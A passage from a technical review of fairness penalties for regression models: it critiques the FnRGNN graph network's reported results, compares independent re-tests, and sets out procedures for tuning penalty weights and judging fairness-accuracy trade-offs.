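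Park and Lim intend this discount to stop bias from spreading through the graph, but it could easily do the opposite. Suppose a feature is 0 for everyone in one group and 10 for everyone in the other, and each person has three neighbours from their own group and one from the other. Plain averaging over neighbours gives 2.5 and 7.5, a gap of 5. With the discount at $\gamma=1$, the averages are 1.1 and 8.9, a gap of 7.8. The similarity factor has nothing to do with fairness, but it may make the model more accurate by giving more weight to neighbours who resemble the person.

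The other two changes are penalties. One is the MMD between the groups' representations, with a Gaussian kernel. The other acts on the predictions, and adds the Sinkhorn divergence to the mean gap and the variance gap. The total loss is

$$\text{MSE}+\lambda_{\text{MMD}}\,\mathrm{MMD}^2+\lambda_{\text{dist}}\big(S_\varepsilon+|\mu_0-\mu_1|+|\sigma_0^2-\sigma_1^2|\big).$$

A single weight, $\lambda_{\text{dist}}$, applies to three terms that partly measure the same thing and do not have the same units. Multiplying the target by 10 increases the mean gap tenfold and the variance gap a hundredfold, so their balance depends on how the developer scales the target.

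Unlike the penalties, the edge weights require the group labels of both the person and their neighbours for every new prediction. A developer who cannot use these labels after training therefore cannot use FnRGNN.

### The data and the rival methods

Park and Lim used four datasets. Pokec-z and Pokec-n, with 67,796 and 66,569 members, are parts of a Slovak social network. The target in both is how complete a member's profile is, and the sensitive attribute is region in Pokec-z and gender in Pokec-n. The NBA data cover 403 basketball players, with minutes per game as the target and nationality as the sensitive attribute. The German data hold credit records for 1,000 people, with gender as the sensitive attribute.

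Park and Lim describe the true outcomes as nearly identical across groups in Pokec-n and similar in NBA. When outcomes are this similar, the lower bound on the error added by requiring parity is close to zero, so small gaps with small errors are expected. Pokec-z, where the groups' average outcomes differ, and German, where the shapes of the outcome distributions also differ, are harder tests.

The methods compared with FnRGNN include FairGNN, which trains an adversary to recover the group from the representations, and a plain graph network with a penalty on the mean gap. A third method, GMMD, from *Fairness-aware Message Passing for Graph Neural Networks* (Zhu, Fu and colleagues, 2023), builds MMD into the averaging step. Each step moves a person's representation a little in the direction that lowers the MMD, towards similar people in the other group and away from similar people in the same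 group, which is the reverse of FnRGNN's discount. GMMD also mixes the person's own features back in at every step, so they are not averaged away.

Most of the comparison methods were designed for classification, and Park and Lim adapted them by switching the loss to squared error. They tuned FnRGNN's penalty weights and $\gamma$ with an automated search, but they do not describe doing the same for the comparison methods.

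### The reported results

Each cell gives the mean squared error and then the mean gap, averaged over five runs. Park and Lim report no spread between runs.

| Data | FairGNN (adversary) | GMMD | Mean matching | FnRGNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec-z | 0.692, 0.042 | 0.034, 0.075 | 0.433, 0.008 | 0.062, 0.017 |
| Pokec-n | 0.588, 0.006 | 0.030, 0.044 | 0.444, 0.001 | 0.051, 0.013 |
| NBA | 1.142, 0.220 | 0.350, 0.116 | 1.641, 0.550 | 0.150, 0.042 |
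| German | 1.014, 0.164 | 1.748, 0.181 | 1.049, 0.001 | 0.699, 0.142 |

On the Pokec data, FnRGNN looks like a sensible compromise between low error and a small mean gap. GMMD has about half of FnRGNN's error but three to four times its mean gap. Mean matching has a smaller gap than FnRGNN but seven to nine times its error. FairGNN's error is more than ten times FnRGNN's.

On the German data, FnRGNN has the lowest error but a mean gap of 0.142, against 0.001 for mean matching. Mean matching may have such a small gap because it learned almost nothing. On the NBA data, two other methods, FMP and REDRESS, have errors of 1.000 and 0.998 and almost no gap in mean or variance. A model that predicted the average for everyone would get the same results if the target had been scaled to a variance of 1. If the German target is scaled the same way, FnRGNN is the only method on that dataset that clearly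 beats predicting the average.

Still, closing the remaining German gap would add little error. If FnRGNN's predictions are right on average within each group, shifting both groups to a common mean would add at most $0.25\times0.142^2\approx0.005$ to an error of 0.699. The shift requires the group label, which FnRGNN already uses.

### Where the accuracy comes from

Park and Lim also removed parts of the system one at a time. The table gives the mean squared error.

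| Data | Plain network | No edge reweighting | No MMD | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec-z | 0.468 | 0.465 | 0.085 | 0.062 |
| Pokec-n | 0.484 | 0.442 | 0.079 | 0.051 |
| NBA | 5.305 | 0.579 | 0.170 | 0.150 |
| German | 1.486 | 0.865 | 0.807 | 0.699 |

The full system is far more accurate than the plain network, but on the Pokec data nearly all of the improvement depends on edge reweighting. Without it, the error on Pokec-z rises to 0.465, almost the plain network's 0.468. Edge reweighting could be reducing the error enough to hide a substantial loss of accuracy from the penalties, so the full system's results don't establish that fairness can be achieved without such a loss.

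On NBA and German, most of the improvement remains without edge reweighting. This is weak evidence that the penalties work, because the plain network's error of 5.305 on NBA is about five times that of always guessing the average. Its training had gone wrong, and almost any constraint on its predictions would have helped.

The comparison between the plain network and the system without edge reweighting holds the edges fixed, and the penalties lower the error in all four datasets. But it measures the penalties' effect on accuracy only in models that are already inaccurate. The comparisons lack a model with reweighted edges and no penalties. Subtracting its error from the full system's would show how much the penalties together add to the error of an accurate model.

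There is a better comparison for MMD alone, because it was added to a system that already had the other parts. This lowered the error by 12 to 35 per cent. A penalty cannot improve the best achievable fit to the training data, so MMD must have helped in some other way, perhaps by reducing overfitting. Some of these differences could also be noise, which we can't check without the spread over the five runs.

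Park and Lim provide no usable test of the Sinkhorn term. They report a version that matches the means instead of the whole distribution, but its figures are identical to those of the mean-matching rival in the main results. If this version had kept the reweighted edges and the MMD penalty, its figures would be very unlikely to match the rival's on every dataset. Both sets of figures probably come from the same runs, in which case the comparison removes everything except mean matching.

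Only the mean squared error on NBA differs, at 1.6414 in the main results and 0.1641 in the ablation. The larger figure must be right. A mean squared error is never below the square of the mean absolute error, which for this model is 0.8016 squared, or about 0.64. The smaller figure would wrongly make mean matching look almost as accurate as the full system, whose error is 0.1495.

### Distances that cannot be right

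The ablation measures FnRGNN's effect on group gaps only by Wasserstein distance, which fell by 73 per cent on Pokec-z, 90 per cent on Pokec-n, 99 per cent on NBA and 42 per cent on German. It does not include the mean gap, so there is no figure for how much FnRGNN reduced the plain network's mean gap.

Park and Lim define their Wasserstein distance as $W_1$, which is never smaller than the mean gap. But the distance they report is smaller than the mean gap in 16 of the 24 combinations of method and dataset, including all four for FnRGNN. On Pokec-z, for example, GMMD has a mean gap of 0.0747 and a reported distance of 0.0028. GMMD's mean gap there is larger than FnRGNN's but its reported distance is smaller, so the two measures rank these methods in opposite order.

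The code may compute a squared distance, which would be smaller than the distance itself for values below 1. That would make 12 of the 16 cases possible, but the other four, including GMMD on Pokec-z, would still be too small. Different scaling for the two measures, or different samples of people, could explain those four. The front page of the public code repository, sybeam27's *FnRGNN*, does not explain how the program scales the targets or calculates the distance. Until someone recomputes the distances from saved predictions, the mean gaps are the safer figures to use.

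### A second group runs the comparison

Kariotakis and Konar tested FnRGNN and other methods on three datasets, over 20 runs. They were promoting a rival method, FairProp, so they had no reason to favour FnRGNN. Their ordinary model was APPNP, a graph network that makes a prediction from each person's own features, then blends it with the neighbours' predictions in ten steps. At each step, FairProp also shifts the groups' predictions so that their averages match.

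The table gives the mean absolute error and then the mean gap between men and women.

| Data | APPNP, no penalty | FairProp | FnRGNN | FairGNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec-z | 0.199, 0.091 | 0.200, 0.000 | 0.249, 0.004 | 0.600, 0.100 |
| Pokec-n | 0.199, 0.152 | 0.199, 0.000 | 0.239, 0.020 | 1.826, 0.453 |
| German | 0.404, 0.089 | 0.481, 0.000 | 0.521, 0.022 | 0.415, 0.070 |

FnRGNN's gaps were 75 to 96 per cent smaller than those of the ordinary model, APPNP, but its errors were 20 to 29 per cent larger. Choosing FnRGNN therefore meant losing accuracy in these tests. The comparison does not show how much of that loss came from the penalties, because APPNP and FnRGNN are different networks. The set-ups also differ from Park and Lim's, with gender instead of region as the attribute on Pokec-z and fewer than a quarter as many edges in the German graph.

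On the German data, several older methods now beat FnRGNN. EDITS, which alters the graph before training, had an error of 0.414 and a gap of 0.024. In Park and Lim's experiments, EDITS had a mean absolute error of 13.05 on German, so their version probably failed or used an unscaled target. FnRGNN compared more favorably on the Pokec data. No other earlier method had a smaller gap, and the only one with a lower error, FMP, left the gap as large as APPNP's.

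FairProp and APPNP share a network, so comparing them isolates how much the error rises when the group averages are made equal at every step. The increase was negligible on the Pokec data but 0.077 on German, which is more than equal averages require. Shifting APPNP's finished predictions to a common mean would move them by at most 0.045 on average, half the original gap, so the error could not rise by more than that. At least 0.03 of the increase must therefore come from training with the shifts in place. Like FnRGNN, FairProp needs everyone's group label to make its predictions.

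The re-test also adds to the evidence that adversarial training can be unstable. On Pokec-n, FairGNN's error was 1.826 with a spread of 5.353, while FnRGNN's spread was 0.005. FairGNN's figures are consistent with one run with an error of about 25 and 19 runs with errors near 0.6. *Stable Fair Graph Representation Learning with Lipschitz Constraint* (2025) also reports unstable training in adversarial methods for graphs. But FairGNN was stable on the other two datasets, with spreads of about 0.02. DAB-GNN, which aligns groups by Wasserstein distance, had a spread of 0.231 on Pokec-z, so adversarial training is not the only source of instability.

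Together, the two studies support a narrower claim than Park and Lim's, that on two large social networks FnRGNN leaves a small mean gap and is much more accurate than the adversarial method. Neither study shows that FnRGNN's penalties don't reduce accuracy, or that all of its parts are necessary.

### An experiment that would isolate each penalty's cost

The remedy is to add one part at a time to the same network, with the same data splits and random seeds.

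| Model | Edge weights | Penalties | Compare with | Difference measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Equal | None | – | – |
| Similarity | Similarity only ($\gamma=0$) | None | Plain | Effect of similar neighbours |
| Discount | Similarity and group discount | None | Similarity | Effect of the group discount |
| One penalty (three versions) | As in Discount | MMD, moments or Sinkhorn | Discount | Price of that penalty alone |
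| All penalties | As in Discount | All three | Discount | Joint price |
| One left out (three versions) | As in Discount | Two of the three | All penalties | Price of the missing penalty when added last |

Here "moments" means the mean and variance gaps, which would need a separate weight from the Sinkhorn term. The plain network must first predict more accurately than always guessing the average, or the penalties will again appear to improve accuracy.

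The penalties overlap, so the experiment has to measure each one both alone and after the others. In the earlier example, closing a gap of 10 added 25 to the squared error. A second penalty on the same gap would then add nothing, but it would add 25 if it were used first, so neither number alone fully describes its effect on the error.

Each version needs to be tested at several penalty weights, so that the developer can compare errors where the remaining gaps match. The measures should include $W_1$ on held-out people and a separate error for each group. Five runs are probably too few. FnRGNN's error on Pokec-z had a spread of 0.021 in the re-test, so a five-run average has a standard error of about 0.009, and twenty runs would halve that standard error.

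Zhu and colleagues ran this kind of comparison for GMMD, though only for classification. On German credit data, removing the fairness term from the averaging step raised accuracy from 72.3 to 74.4 per cent and the parity gap from 2.1 to 6.1 percentage points, averaged over five runs. Because the network stayed the same, a fair estimate is that the term lowered accuracy by about two points there. They also tried an ordinary MMD penalty on the output of a standard graph network. On bail decision data, this left the parity gap at 7.3 points, almost exactly the same as without the penalty.

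Shifting the Discount model's final predictions so that every group has the same mean would provide another reference model with almost no extra work. If a penalty loses more accuracy than this shift but leaves the same mean gap, only its effect on the rest of the distribution can justify the extra loss.

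## Setting the penalty weight and judging the result

No formula gives the right penalty weight for a real model, so a developer has to train at several weights and compare the results. A sound procedure has five steps:

1. Split the records into training, validation and test sets, and standardise the target with the training set's mean and standard deviation.
2. Tune a model without a fairness penalty as thoroughly as the penalised models.
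3. Train penalised models at weights spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale, with several random seeds at each weight.
4. Choose a weight on the validation set, using a rule fixed before training.
5. Measure the models on the untouched test set, and report the whole trade-off curve as well as the chosen model.

### Running the sweep

A standardised target has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so always guessing the average gives a squared error of about 1. Standardising also makes penalty weights comparable between datasets. In the earlier example with incomes in thousands of dollars, a penalty on the unsquared gap closed the gap at $\lambda=5$. With incomes in dollars, the weight would need to be 5,000, because the squared error grows a millionfold and the gap only a thousandfold. A penalty on the squared gap avoids this problem, but MMD with a fixed bandwidth does not.

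The weights should be spaced logarithmically because the gap changes most at small weights. With the squared penalty, the remaining gap in that example was $10/(1+4\lambda)$. Weights of 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 leave gaps of 9.6, 7.1, 2.0, 0.24 and 0.02. Evenly spaced weights of 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 leave gaps of 10, 0.10, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02, so the developer would see no results between no correction and almost full parity.

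In their benchmark of 21 datasets, Petrulionyte and colleagues started with weights of 0, 0.5, 2, 10, 50, 200, 1,000 and 5,000, then added up to four more based on the validation results. On the US crime data, one version of their method ended up with the largest available weight in all five runs when the selection rule put most emphasis on the gap. When the best weight is the largest one tested, a larger one might do better, so the developer should extend the grid.

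Other settings need retuning each time the penalty weight $\lambda$ changes. Berk and colleagues also penalised large coefficients, and chose the strength of that penalty separately for each $\lambda$. The best strength rose with $\lambda$, so keeping the value that suited the model without the fairness penalty would have given worse results.

Five seeds are too few for firm conclusions. Even if one method beats another in all five runs, a two-sided sign test gives $p=0.0625$, as Petrulionyte and colleagues point out.

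Trying many penalty weights takes a lot of computation because each new weight normally requires retraining, as Sakata and Fukuchi (2026) note in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*. They add that in regression, post-processing a single predictor can generate a family of optimal trade-offs between fairness and accuracy. A developer who has group labels for the test records can compare the penalised models with these trade-offs, even if the labels will be missing when the model is in use.

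### Choosing a model that holds up on new people

Petrulionyte and colleagues used two kinds of selection rule. One minimises the validation error plus a fixed multiple of the validation gap. The other picks the most accurate model whose gap is within a set limit. The second is easier to justify when the limit comes from a law or company policy. When no model in a run met the limit, they recorded the limit as unattainable for that run.

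Choosing among many models makes the chosen model look better than it is. Suppose twelve models all have a true gap of 0.10, and the validation set measures each gap with an independent error that has a standard deviation of 0.03. The smallest measured gap will average about 0.05. If the limit is 0.06, at least one model will appear to meet it about two times in three. In practice, the models share validation records, so their errors are correlated and the effect is weaker but remains. Luo and colleagues therefore created additional datasets for tuning.

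A penalty can also overfit, closing the gap for the people in the training data but not for others. The evidence comes from classification. Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, found larger gaps on test data than on training data for every method they tried on the COMPAS reoffending records, especially when there were few training records. In some cases, a fairness penalty doubled the difference between the test gap and the training gap.

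*FRAPPE* (2023) reports a more extreme case. The researchers trained a model on the Adult census data with the MinDiff penalty on false positive rates, but kept group labels for only 0.1 per cent of the training records, fewer than 50 people. The gap among those people soon vanished, but the gap on the test data kept growing as training continued. *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks* (2021) also found that penalties on large image networks could widen the test gap. In *Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime* (2022), MinDiff narrowed the gap less in very large networks than in smaller ones.

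Laakom and colleagues recommend drawing equal numbers from each group in every batch. With 2,500 COMPAS records and gender as the sensitive attribute, this reduced the test gap from 0.098 to 0.008 for an HSIC penalty and from 0.026 to 0.003 for a mean-gap penalty. For a mutual information penalty, the gap fell only from 0.136 to 0.126.

Overfitting may not explain the HSIC result. Without balancing, the test gap was almost the same with 250 records (0.101) as with 2,500. Balancing also strengthens the penalty at the same weight, because HSIC grows as the group shares become more equal, so part of the improvement may come from the stronger penalty. The comparison lists only the gaps, not the accuracy lost.

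### The price of fairness

Berk and colleagues introduced a way to summarise the trade-off curve in 2017. Let $L(f)$ be a model's mean squared error, $D(f)$ its fairness penalty and $f^*$ the best model without the penalty. The price of fairness is

$$\mathrm{PoF}(\alpha)=\frac{\min\{L(f):D(f)\le\alpha D(f^*)\}}{L(f^*)}.$$

A price of 1.2 at $\alpha=0.1$ means that reducing the penalty to a tenth of its original value raises the error by 20 per cent. In the example with a gap of 10, suppose the unpenalised model has an error of 50. Halving the gap reduces the squared penalty to a quarter and adds 6.25 to the error, so the price at $\alpha=0.25$ is 1.125. Closing the gap completely adds 25 to the error, so the price at $\alpha=0$ is 1.5.

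Berk and colleagues calculated the price of fairness for six datasets. Only two had continuous targets (crime rates in 1,994 US communities and sentence lengths for 5,969 prison inmates), and the other four had yes/no outcomes. The price stayed low for sentence lengths and COMPAS but rose steadily for crime rates and the law school data. On the COMPAS and credit-default data, the first reductions in one of their penalties barely raised the error, but beyond a certain point the error rose sharply. They concluded that the trade-off depends heavily on the dataset. Fitting a separate model for each group, which requires the group label, barely improved the trade-off in most cases.

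A low price of fairness can also mean that the original model was poor. Predicting the average for everyone reduces the penalty to zero and gives a squared error equal to the variance of the target, so the ratio can never exceed $1/(1-R^2)$, where $R^2$ is that of the unpenalised model. This limit is 1.11 for an $R^2$ of 0.1, and 10 for an $R^2$ of 0.9. Berk and colleagues acknowledge that linear models perform poorly on some of their datasets, so the ratios are hard to compare across datasets without the underlying errors.

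The choice of accuracy measure can hide a loss too. In *ABCFair*, Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) tested ten fairness methods on predicting from census data who has public health insurance. One fixed penalty kept the AUROC at 81.2 per cent, the same as for the ordinary model, at every limit they set on the gap in average scores between groups. But AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Moving every score halfway towards the overall average would halve the gap and leave the AUROC unchanged, although the scores would be less accurate as probabilities. Correlation has the same weakness in regression, so a developer should report squared error as well.

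### Why the baseline needs tuning

A badly tuned baseline can hide how much accuracy a penalty loses. Suppose an ordinary model has an error of 50 when carefully tuned and 80 with default settings. A carefully tuned penalised model with an error of 75 beats the default model, but the penalty has added 25 to the error of the tuned one.

Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, tested how much tuning matters in image classification, so their results are only indirect evidence about regression. They compared ordinary training with specialised bias-mitigation methods on seven datasets, tuning each method separately on each dataset and using more than 10,000 hours of GPU time. Optimiser, learning rate and pretrained weights affected both accuracy and group gaps more than network depth, batch size and weight decay did. The best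 optimiser varied by dataset, so using the same settings throughout can favour one method by accident.

The table shows averages over five runs for two of the datasets. The CelebA task is to recognise wavy hair, and the groups are men and women. The HAM10000 task is to recognise malignant skin lesions, and the groups are younger and older patients. GapReg and MCDP add group penalties to the loss, while RandAugment only adds altered copies of the training images. All figures are out of 100, and higher is better.

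| Method | CelebA: accuracy | Worse-off group | Parity score | HAM10000: AUROC | Worse-off group | Parity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 86.6 | 83.8 | 67.2 | 88.4 | 84.7 | 81.5 |
| RandAugment | 86.7 | 83.9 | 67.4 | 89.1 | 84.7 | 84.7 |
| GapReg | 85.6 | 83.2 | 75.9 | 85.0 | 82.6 | 96.7 |
| MCDP | 80.3 | 77.1 | 93.1 | 83.0 | 80.3 | 99.6 |

Tan and colleagues conclude that well-tuned ordinary training often matches or beats specialised methods, and that penalties involve pronounced trade-offs. GapReg lowered overall performance on six of the seven datasets and MCDP on four, while RandAugment raised it on all seven.

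This conclusion is about accuracy more than parity. GapReg brought predictions closer to parity on six of the seven datasets and MCDP did so on all seven, while RandAugment barely changed the parity score on CelebA. A developer who wants parity would still need something like a penalty. Tan and colleagues also selected models by their accuracy in each group, which does not favour methods designed for parity.

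Their selection rule gives priority to models that are at least as accurate as the baseline in both groups. On the test data, GapReg's selected models met this standard on none of the seven datasets and were less accurate for both groups on five. Another method, DFR, met it on all seven in validation but only two in testing, which shows why step 5 needs fresh data.

Using a larger model does not remove the need for these checks. Tan and colleagues also tested large vision-language models, which process images and text together. In the Qwen2.5-VL family, the average accuracy gap between groups was 2.9 points for the smallest model, 7.7 for the middle one and 3.4 for the largest.

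### Errors that an average hides

The earlier calculations showed that parity can make predictions much worse for a small group while the overall error hardly changes. In the invented example below, the minority makes up 10 per cent of the population, and the developer accepts models whose overall error rises by no more than 5 per cent.

| Measure | No penalty | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
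| Mean squared error, everyone | 100 | 104.9 | 106 |
| Mean squared error, majority | 100 | 101 | 106 |
| Mean squared error, minority | 100 | 140 | 106 |
| Balanced error | 100 | 120.5 | 106 |
| Average error for minority members with outcomes in the top tenth | −6 | −18 | −8 |

Model A passes and model B fails, even though model A's error for the minority is 40 per cent higher than it would be without a penalty. The balanced error, which averages the two groups' errors with equal weight, reveals this problem.

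The last row shows why errors in the tails need a separate check. Most models underpredict very high outcomes, and a penalty can make this worse by pulling predictions towards the middle. Model A underestimates the most successful minority members by 18 points on average. If an employer uses it to find the best candidates, these people are the most likely to be overlooked.

A developer could instead limit the rise in each group's error to, say, 5 per cent. Allowing no rise at all is less realistic. If the original model is the best possible predictor given the features and the group label, any change to a group's predictions raises that group's expected error, so no model can close the gap and meet that rule. The minority's error also needs a confidence interval. With normally distributed errors and 100 minority members in the test set, the standard error of a mean squared error of 140 is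 about 20.

### What happens to individual predictions

The gap between groups can shrink while some individual predictions change drastically. In *Implementing Fair Regression In The Real World*, Ruf and Detyniecki (2021) compared predictions for the same records before and after a fairness correction with the constraint method of Agarwal and colleagues. On crime rates in US communities, scaled from 0 to 1, the correction reduced the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance between the groups from 0.485 to 0.063. The prediction for one community fell by 0.722, while the largest increase was 0.125. On law students' grades, also scaled from 0 to 1, the distance fell from 0.392 to 0.128, and individual predictions moved by up to 0.123.

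Such changes matter when a business replaces a model already in use. Ruf and Detyniecki give the example of an insurer whose customers would leave if their premiums rose sharply. They suggest capping individual increases or compressing all the changes into a fixed range. Both methods move predictions back towards those of the original model, so they can restore part of the gap between groups.

Some of the large changes may come from the random choice between fitted models in Agarwal and colleagues' method, rather than from parity itself. The average crime prediction also fell by 0.063. If the original predictions were right on average, this shift alone added about 0.004 to the squared error. Adding 0.063 to every prediction would undo the shift without changing the gap.

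The study is less useful for judging accuracy. It reports that the loss on the crime data rose from 0.0013 to 0.003, but both figures are far below the mean squared error of 0.020 for Chzhen and colleagues' unadjusted forest on the same dataset. The study's figures may be standard errors, since the column is labelled "Loss STD". The results for the Adult data are not usable. At the tightest tolerance, the model meant to be fair had a group distance of 0.47, compared with 0.14 for the original, and some predicted probabilities rose by more than 1, which is impossible.

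A developer should report the typical change in individual predictions, the 95th percentile of those changes, and the number of people whose predictions change by more than some meaningful amount. Retraining the ordinary model with a different seed also changes individual predictions, and those changes are a baseline for judging the penalty's effect.

### When the recorded target is biased

All these measures of lost accuracy treat the recorded target as the truth. If the records are biased against one group, they can overstate the loss or even make a gain look like one. Suppose supervisors' performance ratings average 50 in one group and 40 in another of equal size, and a model reproduces these averages. Moving both groups to 45 adds 25 to the squared error against the ratings. Now suppose the second group's ratings are $b$ points too low. Measured against true performance, the same move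 changes the squared error by

$$25-5b.$$

If the ratings are accurate, parity adds 25 to the error. If the whole gap comes from biased ratings, so that $b=10$, parity lowers the error by 25. The break-even point is $b=5$, so parity makes the predictions more accurate only if bias accounts for more than half of the gap.

Defrance and colleagues tested this on real data with a yes/no outcome. Their SchoolPerformance dataset covers 856 students and has two labels for each. One is a person's guess at whether the student would succeed, based on some facts about the student. The other is the actual outcome, which they describe as less biased rather than unbiased. They trained models on the guesses and averaged the results over five seeds. Fairer models were less accurate when judged against the guesses but more accurate when judged against the actual outcomes. The methods with the best trade-off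 on the guesses did worse on the actual outcomes.

Earlier work found a similar pattern. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) reports that *Unlocking fairness*, a 2019 paper by Wick and colleagues, used simulated fair labels and found that fairness and accuracy rose together.

The school result is most relevant when the target is a human judgement, such as a performance rating, and less relevant to targets such as recorded income. It also comes from a single small dataset, and a developer who had the actual outcomes would normally train on them. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) reports the gain from better labels in a face-image task. Training on cleaned labels instead of the originals improved the F1 score, a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms, by 10.18 per cent when evaluated on the cleaned labels.

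Developers rarely have less biased labels, however. Defrance and colleagues call datasets with both biased and less biased labels rare and often small, and their five large census tasks have only one label per person. Without better labels, a developer could blame any loss of accuracy on biased records, and nobody could check. The developer could instead collect less biased labels for a small random sample, or state how large the bias would have to be to reverse the conclusion (5 points in the example above).

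Biased labels can also distort the measured gap in errors. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) reports an experiment with deliberately corrupted labels for CelebA images. When the corruption level rose from 50 to 75 per cent, the accuracy gap measured against the corrupted labels fell from 11.4 to 10.0 per cent, while the true gap rose from 5.5 to 17.0 per cent. Measures of demographic parity avoid this problem because they don't use outcomes.

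### Signs of failure and their likely causes

| Sign | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The gap closes in training but stays open on test data | The penalty has overfitted, often because few records have group labels | More labelled minority records, a smaller model or earlier stopping |
| The chosen model meets the limit in validation but not in testing | The developer picked a lucky result from many models | Separate tuning data and a stricter limit in validation |
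| Almost everyone gets the same prediction, and the standardised error is near 1 | The penalty weight is too large | Smaller weights |
| The minority's predictions bunch together even without a gap to close | Small batches overstate the penalty | An unbiased estimate or larger, balanced batches |
| The gap hardly changes as the weight rises | The penalty cannot detect the difference, for instance because the bandwidth is wrong | A Wasserstein penalty on the predictions, or a different bandwidth |
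| The representations look aligned but the predictions still differ | The head magnifies a small remaining difference | A penalty on the predictions |
| The gap varies widely between seeds while the error is steady | The minority sample is small, or an adversary is lagging behind the model | More runs, balanced batches or a lower learning rate |
| The error falls when the penalty is added | The baseline is badly tuned, or the penalty reduces overfitting | Retuning the baseline |
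| The correlation is steady but the squared error rises | The predictions have shrunk or shifted | A check of their mean and spread |
| Overall error is steady but the minority's error rises | The majority dominates the average | Equal weight for each group's error |
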